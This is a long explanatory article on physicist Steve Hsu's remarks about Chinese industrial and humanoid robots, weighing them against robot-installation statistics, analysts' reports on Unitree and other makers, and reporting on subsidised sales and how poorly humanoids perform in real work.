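# Steve Hsu on Chinese robotics, humanoid robots and embodied AI

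## Who Steve Hsu is and what he has said about Chinese robots

Steve Hsu is an American theoretical physicist, startup founder and podcast host who often comments on the technological rivalry between the United States and China. Robots are a small part of that commentary. In January 2026 Hsu said that China was "way ahead of us" in industrial robots and in automating ports and car assembly lines, and he doubted that American spending on AI would close the gap for some time. He mostly makes such remarks in passing, in hour-long conversations on his podcast, Manifold, where his guests often say more about robots than he does.

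Hsu's own research is far from robotics. With the physicist Xavier Calmet, he studies how radiation from an evaporating black hole could carry information about whatever fell in. According to the biography printed with his *Robots, Small Models, and RL with DeepSeek Alumnus Zihan Wang* and his other episodes, he studied at Caltech and Berkeley, became a junior fellow at Harvard, and held faculty posts at Yale and the University of Oregon. He is now a professor at Michigan State University, where he also served as senior vice president for research and innovation. He advises venture capital firms and founded SafeWeb, Othram, SuperFocus.ai and Genomic Prediction (which helps parents select embryos with lower disease risks), none of which makes robots.

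He has spent a lot of time in China, though. He was there for three weeks in late 2024, his first trip since 2019. He visited Shenzhen around March 2026, and he says in *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* that he was at Tsinghua University in Beijing "quite a lot" that spring and planned another stay for the autumn. His itinerary in *AI Summer 2026*, which he recorded alone in a Taipei hotel, also includes Beijing and Hong Kong.

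### Kinds of robot

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or vehicle. Ryan Julian, who worked at DeepMind on robot foundation models (large neural networks meant to control a robot in situations it has not seen), calls robots "the ultimate capital good" in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* and puts them in a line with power tools and washing machines. That description helps explain why people care about robots, but it covers machines that have very little in common.

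An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that does a fixed task in a factory. Engineers arrange the factory so that the part arrives in the same place every time and the arm can repeat the same motion. Many of these robots need hardly any AI. The number of them is a useful measure of how far a country has automated its factories, but it shows little about machines that have to handle unexpected situations.

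A humanoid robot has a roughly human body and is meant to work in places and with tools made for people. These places haven't been arranged for the robot, so it has to find objects it hasn't seen before and pick them up without dropping them or hitting anyone.

Robotaxis and delivery drones are different again because they do little physical handling. A robotaxi has to perceive traffic and predict what other drivers will do, but it should touch nothing except the road. A drone flies through mostly empty air. Hsu's guest Taylor Ogan told him that in Shenzhen people still do the handling for drone deliveries, carrying orders to the take-off points and bringing back the reusable boxes.

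People easily extend claims about one of these machines to another. For example, more than a billion people watched H1 humanoids from Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots, perform a folk dance during China's 2025 Spring Festival Gala, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*. A rehearsed dance is a good test of balance and of actuators, the motors, gearing and electronics that move a robot's joints. It doesn't show whether the same robot could find a screwdriver in a cluttered drawer, and neither does the number of welding arms in Chinese car plants.

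### The record, November 2024 to August 2026

The earliest entry is a monologue from November 2024, in which Hsu, speaking from Shanghai, described a "quiet confidence" among the scientists, technologists and investors he had met. They thought Chinese firms had mastered or would master a long list of products, including cars, robotics, factory automation and 5G. He said many of them believed that anything made in a factory would eventually come from a Chinese company. It's hard to separate their opinions from his, but he seems to speak for himself when he explains Chinese firms' advantage. He attributes it partly to cheap labour, but more to infrastructure, cooperation between government and companies, and how hard the teams work.

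In May 2025 Hsu talked for 67 minutes with Zihan Wang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University who had been an intern at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The episode's title mentions robots, but they discuss them only in the last few minutes. Wang forecast that robotics could be one of the biggest improvements of the next few years, because language models with vision let a robot understand what a person is asking for. He cautioned that a robot trained on one task still does only "a little bit well" on another. Hsu replied that he agreed with everything, then talked about AI that writes code and review articles. His reply is too general to attribute Wang's forecast to him.

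Two conversations from later in 2025 offer even less of Hsu's own views on robotics. In their summary of *Steve Hsu on China's Tech Frontiers*, from the middle of the year, the hosts of Multipolarity name robotics among the fields where China is making leaps and list drones under military hardware, but the wording is theirs. In September Kyle Chan, who writes a newsletter on industrial policy, told Hsu that China was concentrating on "building blocks for the next generation of technologies", and gave AI and robotics as examples. Their conversation, *Kyle Chan on the Future of US-China Competition*, also covered industrial maximalism, the Chinese school of thought that a country should keep and advance every kind of manufacturing. Hsu's November conversation, *Jian Lian on China's Industrial Policy and Global Strategy*, covered supply chains and the effect of American sanctions on Chinese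 chipmaking.

Hsu stated his own view most plainly on 29 January 2026, in his *Industrial Maximalism and Its Discontents*, with guest Dan Wang, author of the book *Breakneck*. Hsu read out a passage about Chinese factory automation, including Wang's figures, from Wang's annual letter. When Wang asked him what he made of AI, Hsu gave the "way ahead of us" answer. That comparison is Hsu's own, and it concerns industrial robots and automation, not humanoids.

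Around March 2026, Hsu recorded an episode in Shenzhen with Ogan, an American investor who had lived there for three years. Ogan cited robotaxis and delivery drones as things one could see from the window. Hsu himself mentioned robots when he wondered who would collect the gains once "AI plus robots" began to displace human labour.

By August 2026, Hsu had also spoken with Bohan Lou, a Shanghai-born partner at the Silicon Valley venture firm Chemistry. Lou said that before a recent trip he had picked up the view in California that the Chinese build robot hardware as fast as Americans build software, and that they have an edge in data from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely and the recording is used to train it. He came home less sure that China would dominate everything. Hsu agreed with him and moved on to cooperation between the two countries and Chinese scientific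 talent, without discussing the point about robots.

One of Hsu's remarks to Lou is slightly at odds with the Shanghai letter. In 2024 he reported that Chinese technologists "just don't feel like Westerners can compete" in factory goods. In 2026 he told Lou that very few people in China were triumphalist, and that nobody there claimed to be so far ahead that Americans should lose hope. They felt instead that the United States would fail to stop China's rise. The two reports are compatible if the first is about manufacturing and the second about national power as a whole, which is probably the right reading. Still, the difference suggests that "quiet confidence" was a less precise finding than it sounded.

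### What he says about particular companies

Web searches for Hsu's name together with Unitree's turn up no remark of his about the company. Lou brings it up in their conversation as one of China's "juggernauts". The gap is conspicuous because Unitree is the obvious firm to have an opinion on. According to China Tech Bite's *Unitree Going Public*, the company priced its shares for a stock market listing at 150.8 yuan on 6 August 2026, which valued it at about 60.9 billion yuan, or roughly $9 billion.

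Hsu has said more about DJI, BYD and Huawei, though little of it concerns robots as such. DJI, the Shenzhen drone maker, interests him mainly as a business, and he asked Ogan how its employees could turn their shares into cash while the company stayed private. While arguing to Lou that Western investors have too little money in China, he said that all the innovation in drones and solar power, and all of it in electric cars apart from Tesla's, had come from there. Taken literally, that claim about innovation is too strong. Dan Wang had reminded him in January that Bell Labs, in New Jersey, invented the solar panel.

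Hsu mentions the electric-car maker BYD in an anecdote. A well-known Silicon Valley venture capitalist, whom he doesn't name, wanted to see Chinese industry for himself. Hsu put him in touch with Ogan, who arranged a tour of an electric-car company, some test drives and a lunch with BYD's second-in-command. Hsu said he assumed the venture capitalist was "a little bit blown away by the manufacturing capability", but an assumption about someone else's reaction is weak evidence about BYD.

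Hsu reserves his warmest praise for Huawei, which he called one of the most impressive technology companies in the world. He admired its ownership by its employees, which he compared to a food co-op in Brooklyn, but allowed that the company was "not so good at AI right now". Ogan, not Hsu, claimed that Huawei makes the best autonomous driving system in the world. Hsu also retold the story of the Mate 60, a phone with a Chinese-made processor that Huawei launched while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. Many observers took the launch for a government gesture, but Huawei staff told Ogan, who told Hsu, that the company never asked for approval. Hsu concludes that Xi Jinping can't approve every decision in an economy this complex. His listeners get the story third-hand, from people with a reason to tell it that way, but his conclusion is plausible enough without it.

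### Shenzhen, then and now

Hsu first saw Shenzhen in the early 1990s, when he stopped in Hong Kong after a physics conference in Japan and took a tour bus to the special economic zone. Hsu recalled that the streets were mud and high-rises were going up where there were no sidewalks yet. The bus kept getting stuck behind construction vehicles and bicycles. The staff at a state-run tourist shop had no idea what customer service was, and he compared the experience to meeting North Koreans today. Thousands of people were arriving to work in the first factories, which made shoes and cheap rubber goods.

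He came back often about fifteen years ago, when he was working with the genomics company BGI, and stayed in an older part of town that he now calls "a dump" compared with the newer districts. In 2026 he talked to Ogan on the 22nd floor of a building overlooking the bay, near one of the world's tallest towers. He said all of this had happened within one generation and he couldn't imagine it happening anywhere else.

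Watching that could easily lead a person to distrust any fixed picture of China, and this distrust runs through everything Hsu says about the country. In the Shanghai letter he warned that even the world's leading expert on China would now be wrong after ten years of not paying attention. He told Lou that people judge Chinese science by "lagging, backwards-looking indicators". Hsu looks at how fast things are moving and extrapolates. This has served him well for manufactured goods, and it gives him a reasonable basis for expecting Chinese robots to improve quickly, but he can't tell from the trend how good they are this year. Shenzhen is also about the most favourable place in the world to extrapolate from. Ogan called it "a carve out of China" and said there would never be another.

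There are other reasons to be cautious about this record. A few weeks of visits and dinners can't give Hsu a representative picture, and the people he met were mostly benefiting from Chinese technology. He often says he can't repeat what they told him, so his listeners hear his conclusion without the evidence. The industrial sites he describes passing in Shanghai belonged to SMIC, which makes chips, and SMEE, which makes chipmaking machines, rather than to robot makers. He also tells his audience to distrust what the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the big American papers report about China, and to travel there or watch travel videos instead. Visiting is good advice, but Lou, who grew up in Shanghai, remarked that many visiting investors get "the gringo tour".

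Ogan's claims need particular care because he supplied so many of the vivid details about machines on the streets. He runs Snowbull Capital, a fund that invests in Chinese technology companies, and he told Hsu that he was close to launching a way for Americans to buy stakes in private Chinese firms. His living depends on other people believing that Chinese technology is worth buying. He may well be right about the drones and the robotaxis, and anyone who visits Shenzhen can check. Hsu has acknowledged the same kind of financial interest in another investor, Louis Gave. When he cited Gave to Lou, he pointed out that Gave was to some extent "talking his book".

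## Why manufacturing depth could give China the lead

In January 2026, Hsu read aloud from Dan Wang's annual letter for 2025 just before telling Wang that China was "way ahead of us". In the passage, Wang responds to people who expect automation to save American manufacturing. He writes that Chinese factories already tend to be ahead on automation, and that this is a big part of why Tesla's workers in China are more productive than its workers in California. He adds that China "regularly installs as many robots as the rest of the world put together" and can also supply more training data for AI. He warns against letting automation become an excuse for "magical thinking" instead of doing the hard work of building capacity.

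Wang didn't elaborate on robots. He talked about the dangers of AI and asked Hsu for his view, and Hsu's comparison of industrial robots, ports and car assembly lines was part of his answer. Hsu's "I agree with you" was about magical thinking. The claims about Tesla, robot installations and training data are Wang's, and the claim about ports is Hsu's alone. Neither man explained in that exchange how China got ahead.

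### Parts, prices and practice

The argument for a Chinese lead depends on manufacturing depth, which means having a product's suppliers, engineers, factories and customers close together and at large scale. China makes cars, drones and phones in huge numbers, and robots need many of the same parts. A Chinese robot maker can therefore get parts cheaply and redesign its machines often. Its many rivals are doing the same, so prices fall, more customers buy robots, and the makers learn from data on how those robots perform. Hsu mainly contributes the point about rivalry. The argument about parts, costs and redesign comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and the argument about deployment and data comes mostly from ChinaPower, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

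According to Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, China's humanoid makers share suppliers with its car and drone industries. China assembled 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, about 41% of them electric or plug-in hybrids, and its drone industry draws on more than 3,000 component makers. These suppliers were already making motors, motor drives, batteries and encoders (sensors that report how far a joint has turned) when humanoid makers needed them. Drone makers had earlier benefited from phone parts in the same way, as the price of GPS fell from $800 in 2003 to under $14 in 2013. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, report that foreign robot companies with factories in China set up many of the supply chains that domestic firms later adopted and improved.

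SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, from March 2025, estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. If an arm cost $10,000 to build in China, it would cost $22,000 in the United States, and $1 million would pay for 100 arms in China but only about 45 in the United States. If every arm worked the same hours, the Chinese arms would also accumulate more than twice the operating experience. Moving final assembly to America doesn't remove the problem, because even parts with a "Made in USA" label rely heavily on Chinese components and materials.

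The estimate covers only the cost of building one kind of arm, a light model that can work alongside people. A factory also pays for the seller's margin and for installation. An arm that costs 2.2 times as much pays for itself just as quickly if the labour it replaces also costs 2.2 times as much, so the higher building cost needn't stop American factories from automating. That cost is a much worse problem for an American company trying to sell robots against Chinese competitors.

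Speed of redesign may matter as much as cost. SemiAnalysis compares DJI with the American camera company GoPro, which released its Karma drone in 2016. GoPro designed in California and manufactured mostly in China, Malaysia and Japan, so each new version probably took several weeks to come back for testing. DJI could get a part from a Shenzhen factory within hours. Its competing drone cost slightly less than the Karma, had 50% more battery life and could avoid obstacles. GoPro had to recall the Karma after some lost power in use. The comparison is a good one because GoPro used Chinese factories too, but its engineers were too far away from them. Still, this is one failed product, and SemiAnalysis is partly guessing about how GoPro worked.

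Hsu quoted Wang on the "ferocity of market competition" in China and contrasted it with the United States. He said American companies look for monopolies, and some have enough influence in Washington to keep them. The Chinese government, he said, "likes to see these companies beat each other up", which drives profits towards zero but may be good for consumers. When he asked whether this was a caricature, Wang thought it "pretty fair". Investors bear part of the cost. Wang pointed out that the Shanghai stock index had been mostly flat for twenty years, which dismayed Hsu, who invests in both countries. Chinese robot makers have many competitors, with Knuhtsen and colleagues counting about 200 humanoid companies in the country.

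Cheaper robots then spread to more factories. Grant-Chapman and colleagues explain that a robot replaces continual wages with one large upfront payment, so it makes most sense for a factory that can spread that payment over a large output. Their example is a Chang'an car plant in Chongqing, where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help to assemble a car every 60 seconds, at 20% less cost than traditional methods. As prices fall, industries with less to spend also buy robots. Installations in China's food and drink industry rose 86% in 2024, though from a low base. An ageing population and rising wages also encourage factories to automate.

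The last step in the argument, that deploying more robots yields useful training data, is weaker. Language models learned from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of recorded movement, so robot companies have to collect movement data from machines in use. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think Chinese firms have a decisive lead in collecting it. But data from a welding arm that repeats the same weld thousands of times would do little to help a robot in an unfamiliar room.

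The skills people learn from deploying robots are probably more transferable. Kyle Chan told Hsu that a factory needs many people who can place, operate and repair its robots, and China has a great many factories in which to train such people. One of the two men (the transcript doesn't label the speaker) added that fitting robot arms around a car so that they can all weld at once is a difficult spatial problem, and that a good solution saves floor space. Someone who has solved it in one plant can presumably solve it faster in the next.

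### How much is Beijing's doing?

In the same conversation Hsu said that China was advancing very fast in almost every advanced industry at once, and gave humanoid robotics as an example. He rarely mentions humanoids, and he said nothing more specific about them here. He credited China's enormous supply of young engineers and a government that knows which fields to fund and is willing to "get out of the way" while market competition determines which companies win. This fits his conclusion from Huawei's phone launch that Chinese companies make large decisions without asking Beijing. Chan broadly agreed, having found something similar in his research on high-speed rail, where project companies run by a hundred people or fewer managed lines worth billions of dollars.

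Others give the state more credit. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) quotes Jane Heffner, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), who attributes China's success in modernising its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, but IFR has made the same argument itself. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report of more than $20 billion in government support for robotics in late 2024 and early 2025, including grants, loans and tax credits. Much of the financing comes from provinces and cities rather than the central government. Grant-Chapman and colleagues still consider commercial causes "arguably even more important", because the robot industry could hardly have grown without the rest of Chinese manufacturing around it.

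Hsu's description fits a car maker that buys robot arms to save money well, but it fits humanoids less well, because in at least one case a state-backed customer has helped determine which firms succeed. In 2025 the state-affiliated telecoms company China Mobile, which is also an investor in Unitree, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and other domestic firms.

### Industrial maximalism

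Chan coined the phrase "industrial maximalism" for the views of Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University. In an interview with the Chinese website Guancha, Lu argued that China should commit even more to manufacturing and that even its steel industry doesn't have too much capacity. Western critics say almost the reverse, that China has too much industrial capacity and should consume more and produce less. Chan told Hsu that Lu thinks societies naturally lose their industry over time unless someone intervenes, especially in the financial system, to keep money flowing into it.

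Dan Wang told Hsu about an older and looser version of this argument, held by the Industrial Party, an online movement rather than a real party. Its members believe China was invaded and partly colonised almost entirely because it was backward in science and technology, and that society should organise itself around catching up. One of their favourite texts is a collaborative fantasy in which modern people travel back to the Ming dynasty and industrialise the island of Hainan.

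The doctrine's practical appeal for robotics is that it keeps suppliers in business. Chan told Hsu that a company or industry that looks unprofitable may be one that many others depend on. In Schneider's *The Robots Are Here*, a ChinaTalk conversation from June 2026, Niko Ciminelli gives the example of magnets. He says that many American companies wind their own motors but buy the magnets from abroad, and that even neodymium from American sources goes to China for processing. A country that has given up such industries can't easily get them back when a new product needs them. The cost is the money tied up in industries that no new product ever needs, and the maximalists have no obvious way to identify those industries in advance.

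Hsu has explained this outlook sympathetically without adopting it. Speaking with Chan, he proposed to argue both sides. On the critics' side, he described the Chinese as people who keep building factories in a race to the bottom and ought to relax a little. On the Chinese side, he cited Western technology embargoes and General MacArthur's wish to use nuclear weapons during the Korean War, and said one couldn't blame the Chinese for wanting to catch up fast. Speaking with Wang, he talked "as if" he were an industrial maximalist and described a hidden world war that China has to win before it can relax. When he said "I'm not endorsing it" in that conversation, he was referring to the story of China's national humiliation, not to maximalism.

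His own prescription is milder. He told Chan that the United States should become good enough to stay ahead in the industries it wants to keep, which are far from all of them. He hopes the country can still rebuild its factories, and he told Wang that many of his listeners belong to an "Industrial Party of America", entrepreneurs who can't understand why it fails to do so.

### What the robot counts show

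IFR, the industry association whose statistics nearly everyone in this debate uses, counts the new industrial robots that factories install each year. According to its *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), China installed 295,000 in 2024, 54% of the world total, and had 2,027,000 in operation. Those were the latest figures when Hsu and Wang spoke, and they support Wang's claim about the rest of the world put together.

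The gap has since widened. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500, up 12%, and overtook Japan for second place. The US share was about 6%, much the same as the year before, and China installed roughly nine times as many robots as the United States.

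Despite its two million industrial robots, China trails the United States in robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* puts China at 166 in 2024, 22nd in the world, and the United States at 307, eighth. Many people remember China being ahead because IFR's earlier *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* gave it 470 for 2023, against 295 for the United States. The blogger ameliakmichael argued in *China's Robot Density is Overstated* that China's figure was nearly three times too high because IFR was using a very narrow count of Chinese factory workers. IFR now uses updated labour data from China's statistics bureau. Dividing China's robot total by the new density gives a workforce of about 122 million.

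So Hsu's "way ahead of us" is right about the number of industrial robots but wrong about robots per worker. The total matters more for the manufacturing argument, because suppliers gain scale from the number of robots they help to build. Robots per worker is the better measure of how automated factories are, and by that measure Chinese factories are, on average, not more automated than American ones.

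Hsu has a stronger case on car plants, which can be much more advanced than the average factory. Xinhua reports that China's automotive industry installed 78,900 robots in 2025, up 38%. That is twice as many as all American industries together. IFR's figures are for factories, so they can't confirm or refute what he said about ports.

Hsu would probably reply that the trend matters more than the level. He told Chan about charts he posts on X in which a rising Chinese line crosses a flat American one, with a small skull marking what comes after. China's robot density rose 17% in 2024, while North America's rose 4%, according to the IFR. If US density grew at the North American rate and both rates held, China would pass the United States around 2029. This projection is crude, but it doesn't assume anything very unusual.

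Using robots is also different from making them. Chinese suppliers provided 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, whereas ten years earlier nearly three quarters were imports. Yet they had only 31% of the market in the automotive industry, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. Most new robots on China's car assembly lines, Hsu's example of Chinese superiority, therefore come from foreign brands. In 2025, foreign suppliers' installations in China rose 27%, against 15% for domestic firms, and the domestic share fell to 55%. This is only one year of data, but it counts against the idea that domestic firms must keep gaining share.

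The humanoid market is tiny by comparison. Grant-Chapman and colleagues estimate that 16,000 humanoids were sold worldwide in 2025, most of them made by Chinese firms. They warn that Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate, since buyers can collect subsidies for robots and start-ups like to advertise large orders. China would still be well ahead in output even if its sales were considerably overstated.

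### Unitree as a test case

Unitree is the company that best fits the manufacturing argument. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, built a cheap four-legged robot for his master's thesis and had worked at DJI. He started the company in 2016, at the age of 26, and sold robot dogs to university laboratories that couldn't afford the usual $70,000 to $100,000 for a legged machine. Knuhtsen and colleagues give these prices:

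| Model | Type | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laikago | Robot dog | 2018 | $45,000 |
| A1 | Robot dog | 2020 | $15,000 |
| Go1 | Robot dog | 2021 | from $2,700 |
| Go2 | Robot dog | 2026 | from $1,600 |
| H1 | Humanoid | 2024 | about $90,000 |
| G1 | Humanoid | 2024 | $30,000–50,000 |
| G1 | Humanoid | 2026 | $27,300 before tax |

Building robot dogs prepared Unitree for humanoids because both need actuators, which account for 50 to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. People close to Unitree told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the H1 was essentially a robot dog standing on two legs. Unitree makes its own actuators, and Ciminelli gives Schneider a good reason for this. Designs are still changing and workers assemble most Chinese robots by hand, so a company that outsources production too early can no longer see the details it needs in order to improve.

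Unitree's choice of actuator was a gamble. Many robots use a small motor with a large gearbox, which multiplies the motor's turning force by 30, 100 or even 200. Unitree uses a large motor with a small, simple gearbox, usually with a ratio below 20. This can be up to 80% cheaper, and many suppliers can make the gears on ordinary equipment. But the motor has to supply more of the turning force itself, so it draws more current, and the heat it produces rises with the square of the current.

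The early G1 could carry a couple of kilograms for about five minutes and then needed half an hour or more to cool down. Unitree changed the motors to waste less current, packed in more copper to lower the resistance, and added cooling around the pelvis. Reyk Knuhtsen told Schneider that the robot can now manage about five minutes of work with ten minutes of rest, and sometimes ten minutes of work with ten to fifteen of rest. The robot is still a poor worker, but this is a large improvement in about two years, and it is what one would expect if nearby suppliers speed up redesign. SemiAnalysis had no access to endurance tests, so the evidence comes from users and from inspection of the hardware.

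*The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market. In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues heard that Unitree was about to ship its 10,000th. They estimate its gross margin on the G1 at 67%, which implies that each robot costs about $9,000 to make, before research and other overheads. A margin that high doesn't fit Hsu's picture of companies competing until none makes a profit. Either price competition hasn't properly started or Unitree is well ahead of its 200 rivals. Either way, it has plenty of room to cut prices, and Knuhtsen and colleagues have already heard of deals well under $20,000.

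The analysts expect Unitree to follow DJI and BYD, which each mastered one expensive component (the flight controller for DJI, the battery for BYD) and used it to open up a market that barely existed. BYD sold 189,000 electric cars in 2020 and 600,000 in 2021, after a new design made its cheap batteries practical for ordinary drivers. These precedents are impressive, but the analysts picked them knowing that both companies had succeeded. Drones and cars also had obvious uses once they worked, whereas most of Unitree's customers so far want its humanoids for research or entertainment.

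Investors are betting heavily on the comparison anyway. In August 2026, Unitree priced its shares for a Shanghai listing at a $9 billion valuation, or about $1.6 million for every humanoid it shipped in 2025. Unitree also sells robot dogs, but the valuation still only makes sense if sales grow enormously.

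## Whether a lead in making robots is a lead in useful robots

Chinese companies make more than four-fifths of the world's humanoid robots, but few of their customers use them for work they would otherwise pay a person to do. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, thinks this is a reason to distrust the excitement about the robots. He argues that China is slow at diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy. In *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (2026), he complains that whenever he gives a talk about China's slow diffusion, a man in the audience asks about its advantage in embodied AI. Ding describes him as someone who has been to China once or twice, has seen only the biggest cities and prefers anecdotes to data.

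Ding answers him by translating an investigation by Zinan Li, Shen Yuan and Yumeng Xu, reporters at the Chinese outlet LatePost. They conclude that neither the technology nor the finances of China's robot companies justify what investors are paying for them.

### Where the money comes from

Investors put 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) into Chinese embodied AI in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). Customers spent far less. *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*, by Chan Ho-Him of the Associated Press (2026), cites a Morgan Stanley figure of just over 2 billion yuan for Chinese humanoid orders in all of 2025. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the investment total also covers companies that don't make humanoids, but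 that probably doesn't account for a gap of more than forty to one.

Many of the orders come from buyers with a stake in the seller. In the arrangement LatePost describes, a local state-owned company buys shares in a robot maker, and the two set up a joint venture to build a centre where robots collect training data. The state-owned company also buys a lot of the maker's robots, which raises the maker's revenue. Four of the five biggest customers in one robot company's prospectus were local governments or state-affiliated bodies. When a leading robot company applied for a stock market listing in late 2025, its auditors made it leave out some revenue that they judged came from related parties.

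These sales are real, since the maker does build and deliver the robots, but they are little evidence of whether a customer with nothing else to gain would have bought them. In Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China’s Humanoid Robotics Moment*, Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who toured the industry in spring 2026, also describes companies selling humanoids to factories that their own investors owned or ran.

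The data centres have also had trouble with their plan to buy robots, record them performing tasks and recover part of the cost by selling the recordings back to robot companies. Visitors told LatePost that they found robots idle and data unsold. One centre bought 80 million yuan worth of robots, then resold some to schools when it became clear that recovering the cost would take too long. An executive at the robot company Lxson joked that anyone can sell at least 500 robots of any kind, because 500 competitors will each buy one to study.

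Subsidies add to demand. Some provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or offer discounts on humanoids, according to *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. But *China's Humanoid Robots Aren’t Ready* (Rui, 2026) reports that new rules against wasteful competition have made open subsidies harder to offer, so cities increasingly buy shares in robot makers instead. Officials don't want to lose public money, so they press the companies to show sales early. That pressure gives robot makers a strong reason to sell to their own shareholders, which probably explains much of what LatePost found.

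The central government also warned publicly of a bubble in 2025. It has since restricted stock market listings by humanoid makers, according to The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut*.

### Who uses humanoids, and how well they work

LatePost found that research uses accounted for over 70% of Unitree's revenue in 2025 and industrial uses for less than 10%. About half of the industrial share was for corporate tours, which leaves less than 5% of revenue for anything like factory work. Other companies sell humanoids as museum guides, security guards and performers, or to state-owned companies for use in power plants and data centres. Matrix Robotics in Shanghai told Chan Ho-Him that it had about 1,000 orders, some from coffee chains and hotels, for a humanoid priced at around $99,000. It had made only a few hundred of them.

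UBTech, a Shenzhen company, has gone furthest into factories. It sold more than 1,000 humanoids in 2025. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) describes a team of its humanoids lifting boxes, assembling parts and checking quality at a plant of the electric-car maker Zeekr in March of that year. MERICS describes UBTech's work in car factories as tests of limited tasks. UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

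Half as efficient may be too high an estimate. At a bearing factory, LatePost's reporters watched a robot take 70 seconds to pick up one bearing and put it in a nearby bin. They thought it would be useless there even at ten times the speed. Another robot took 90 seconds to pick up a box, turn, walk to a shelf and put an item down. An investment banker told them that a third spent 15 minutes folding a towel and didn't finish. Investors value one of the companies behind these demonstrations at about $6 billion. The reporters may have picked the worst examples they saw, but the banker was assessing the company as an investment, so its engineers had good reason to show him something that worked.

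Humanoids are a poor investment even on the founder's figure. MERICS cites a calculation by Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, that a humanoid replacing one worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year can cost at most 160,000 yuan if it is to pay for itself within two years. Chinese humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. At that price, a robot working one shift at half a person's pace would take 7.5 to 12.5 years to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Running it for two shifts would halve that time, if the robot lasted.

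Lower prices alone wouldn't solve the problem. MERICS puts the price of Unitree's small G1 at about €11,650, or less than 100,000 yuan. That is already well under Guotai's limit for replacing a worker, but the G1 can't do the worker's job, and Unitree still earns very little from factories.

Homes are harder still, because each is different and a mistake can hurt someone. A company in Beijing offers a cleaning service with a robot that sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags, but the company sends a human cleaner along with the robot. One customer found the robot amazing to watch, but inefficient and too big for a small house.

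*China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part III* (Lucia, 2026), a report for the technology outlet TechNode, found that large repeat orders were still limited in September. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, told TechNode to watch for such orders and for how quickly customers recover their costs. Repeat orders are a good test because a company may buy its first robot out of curiosity, or because a subsidy covers part of the price, but it is much less likely to buy a hundred more if the first one didn't work.

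None of this means that American humanoids are any better. Chan Ho-Him reports that start-ups in the United States and Japan are also struggling to find industrial buyers. Lucia cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that five Chinese companies shipped 86% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. The sceptics' evidence shows that China leads in a product nobody has yet made very useful.

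### Dancing, remote control and training

Videos of kickboxing humanoids make the robots look much more capable than this. MERICS says that the robots in such videos seldom act autonomously and that their makers have either programmed the movements in advance or had a person control them. It doesn't estimate how common each method is. Triolo explains that in the mass dances at Chinese New Year, each robot carries out its own movements, but an operator or a central computer starts the sequence.

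Rui, who runs investor tours of Chinese technology companies as Tech Buzz China, judges humanoids on body control, autonomy, and physical interaction with their surroundings. The best ones are much better at body control than at the other two. The Shenzhen company EngineAI taught a robot to do a cartwheel using only videos and less than ten hours of computing. A cartwheel depends almost entirely on the robot's own joints and balance, while folding a shirt also requires it to handle cloth that lies differently each time.

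Companies rely heavily on data from teleoperation to teach that kind of skill. Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) describes a centre with 40 trainers and dozens of mock workplaces and homes that produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is about 500 per trainer, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour day. CBS News' *Inside China's relentless race to develop humanoid robot helpers*, also from Wuhan that November, opens with a child-sized yellow robot dancing for visitors in a lobby.

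In Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, Rui visited a UBTech training centre paid for by the city government, which also owns part of UBTech through government-linked funds. Teaching a robot one task there takes roughly 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, and many of the recorded movements are unusable. Rui's group tried the controls and found the work much harder than it looked. If the Wuhan centre's 40 trainers needed as many hours per task, they could teach about one task a day, or a few hundred a year. That might be enough for a single factory, but a household would soon need a task the robots hadn't been taught.

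Liuzhou plans to resell its data to other robot companies. When Rui asked whether recordings from one company's robots would work on another's, the attitude was that this could wait. This is a serious gap in the plan, because robots differ in their joints, hands and sensors, and MERICS says the lack of common standards makes datasets hard to share. The unsold recordings LatePost reported on may be an early sign of the same problem.

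Some companies are looking for ways to collect training data without people guiding robots by hand. EngineAI extracts movements from ordinary video, and Galbot, a Beijing company, generates much of its data in simulation. If these methods work well enough, having thousands of people to guide robots will be less of an advantage.

### Nvidia chips and the missing model

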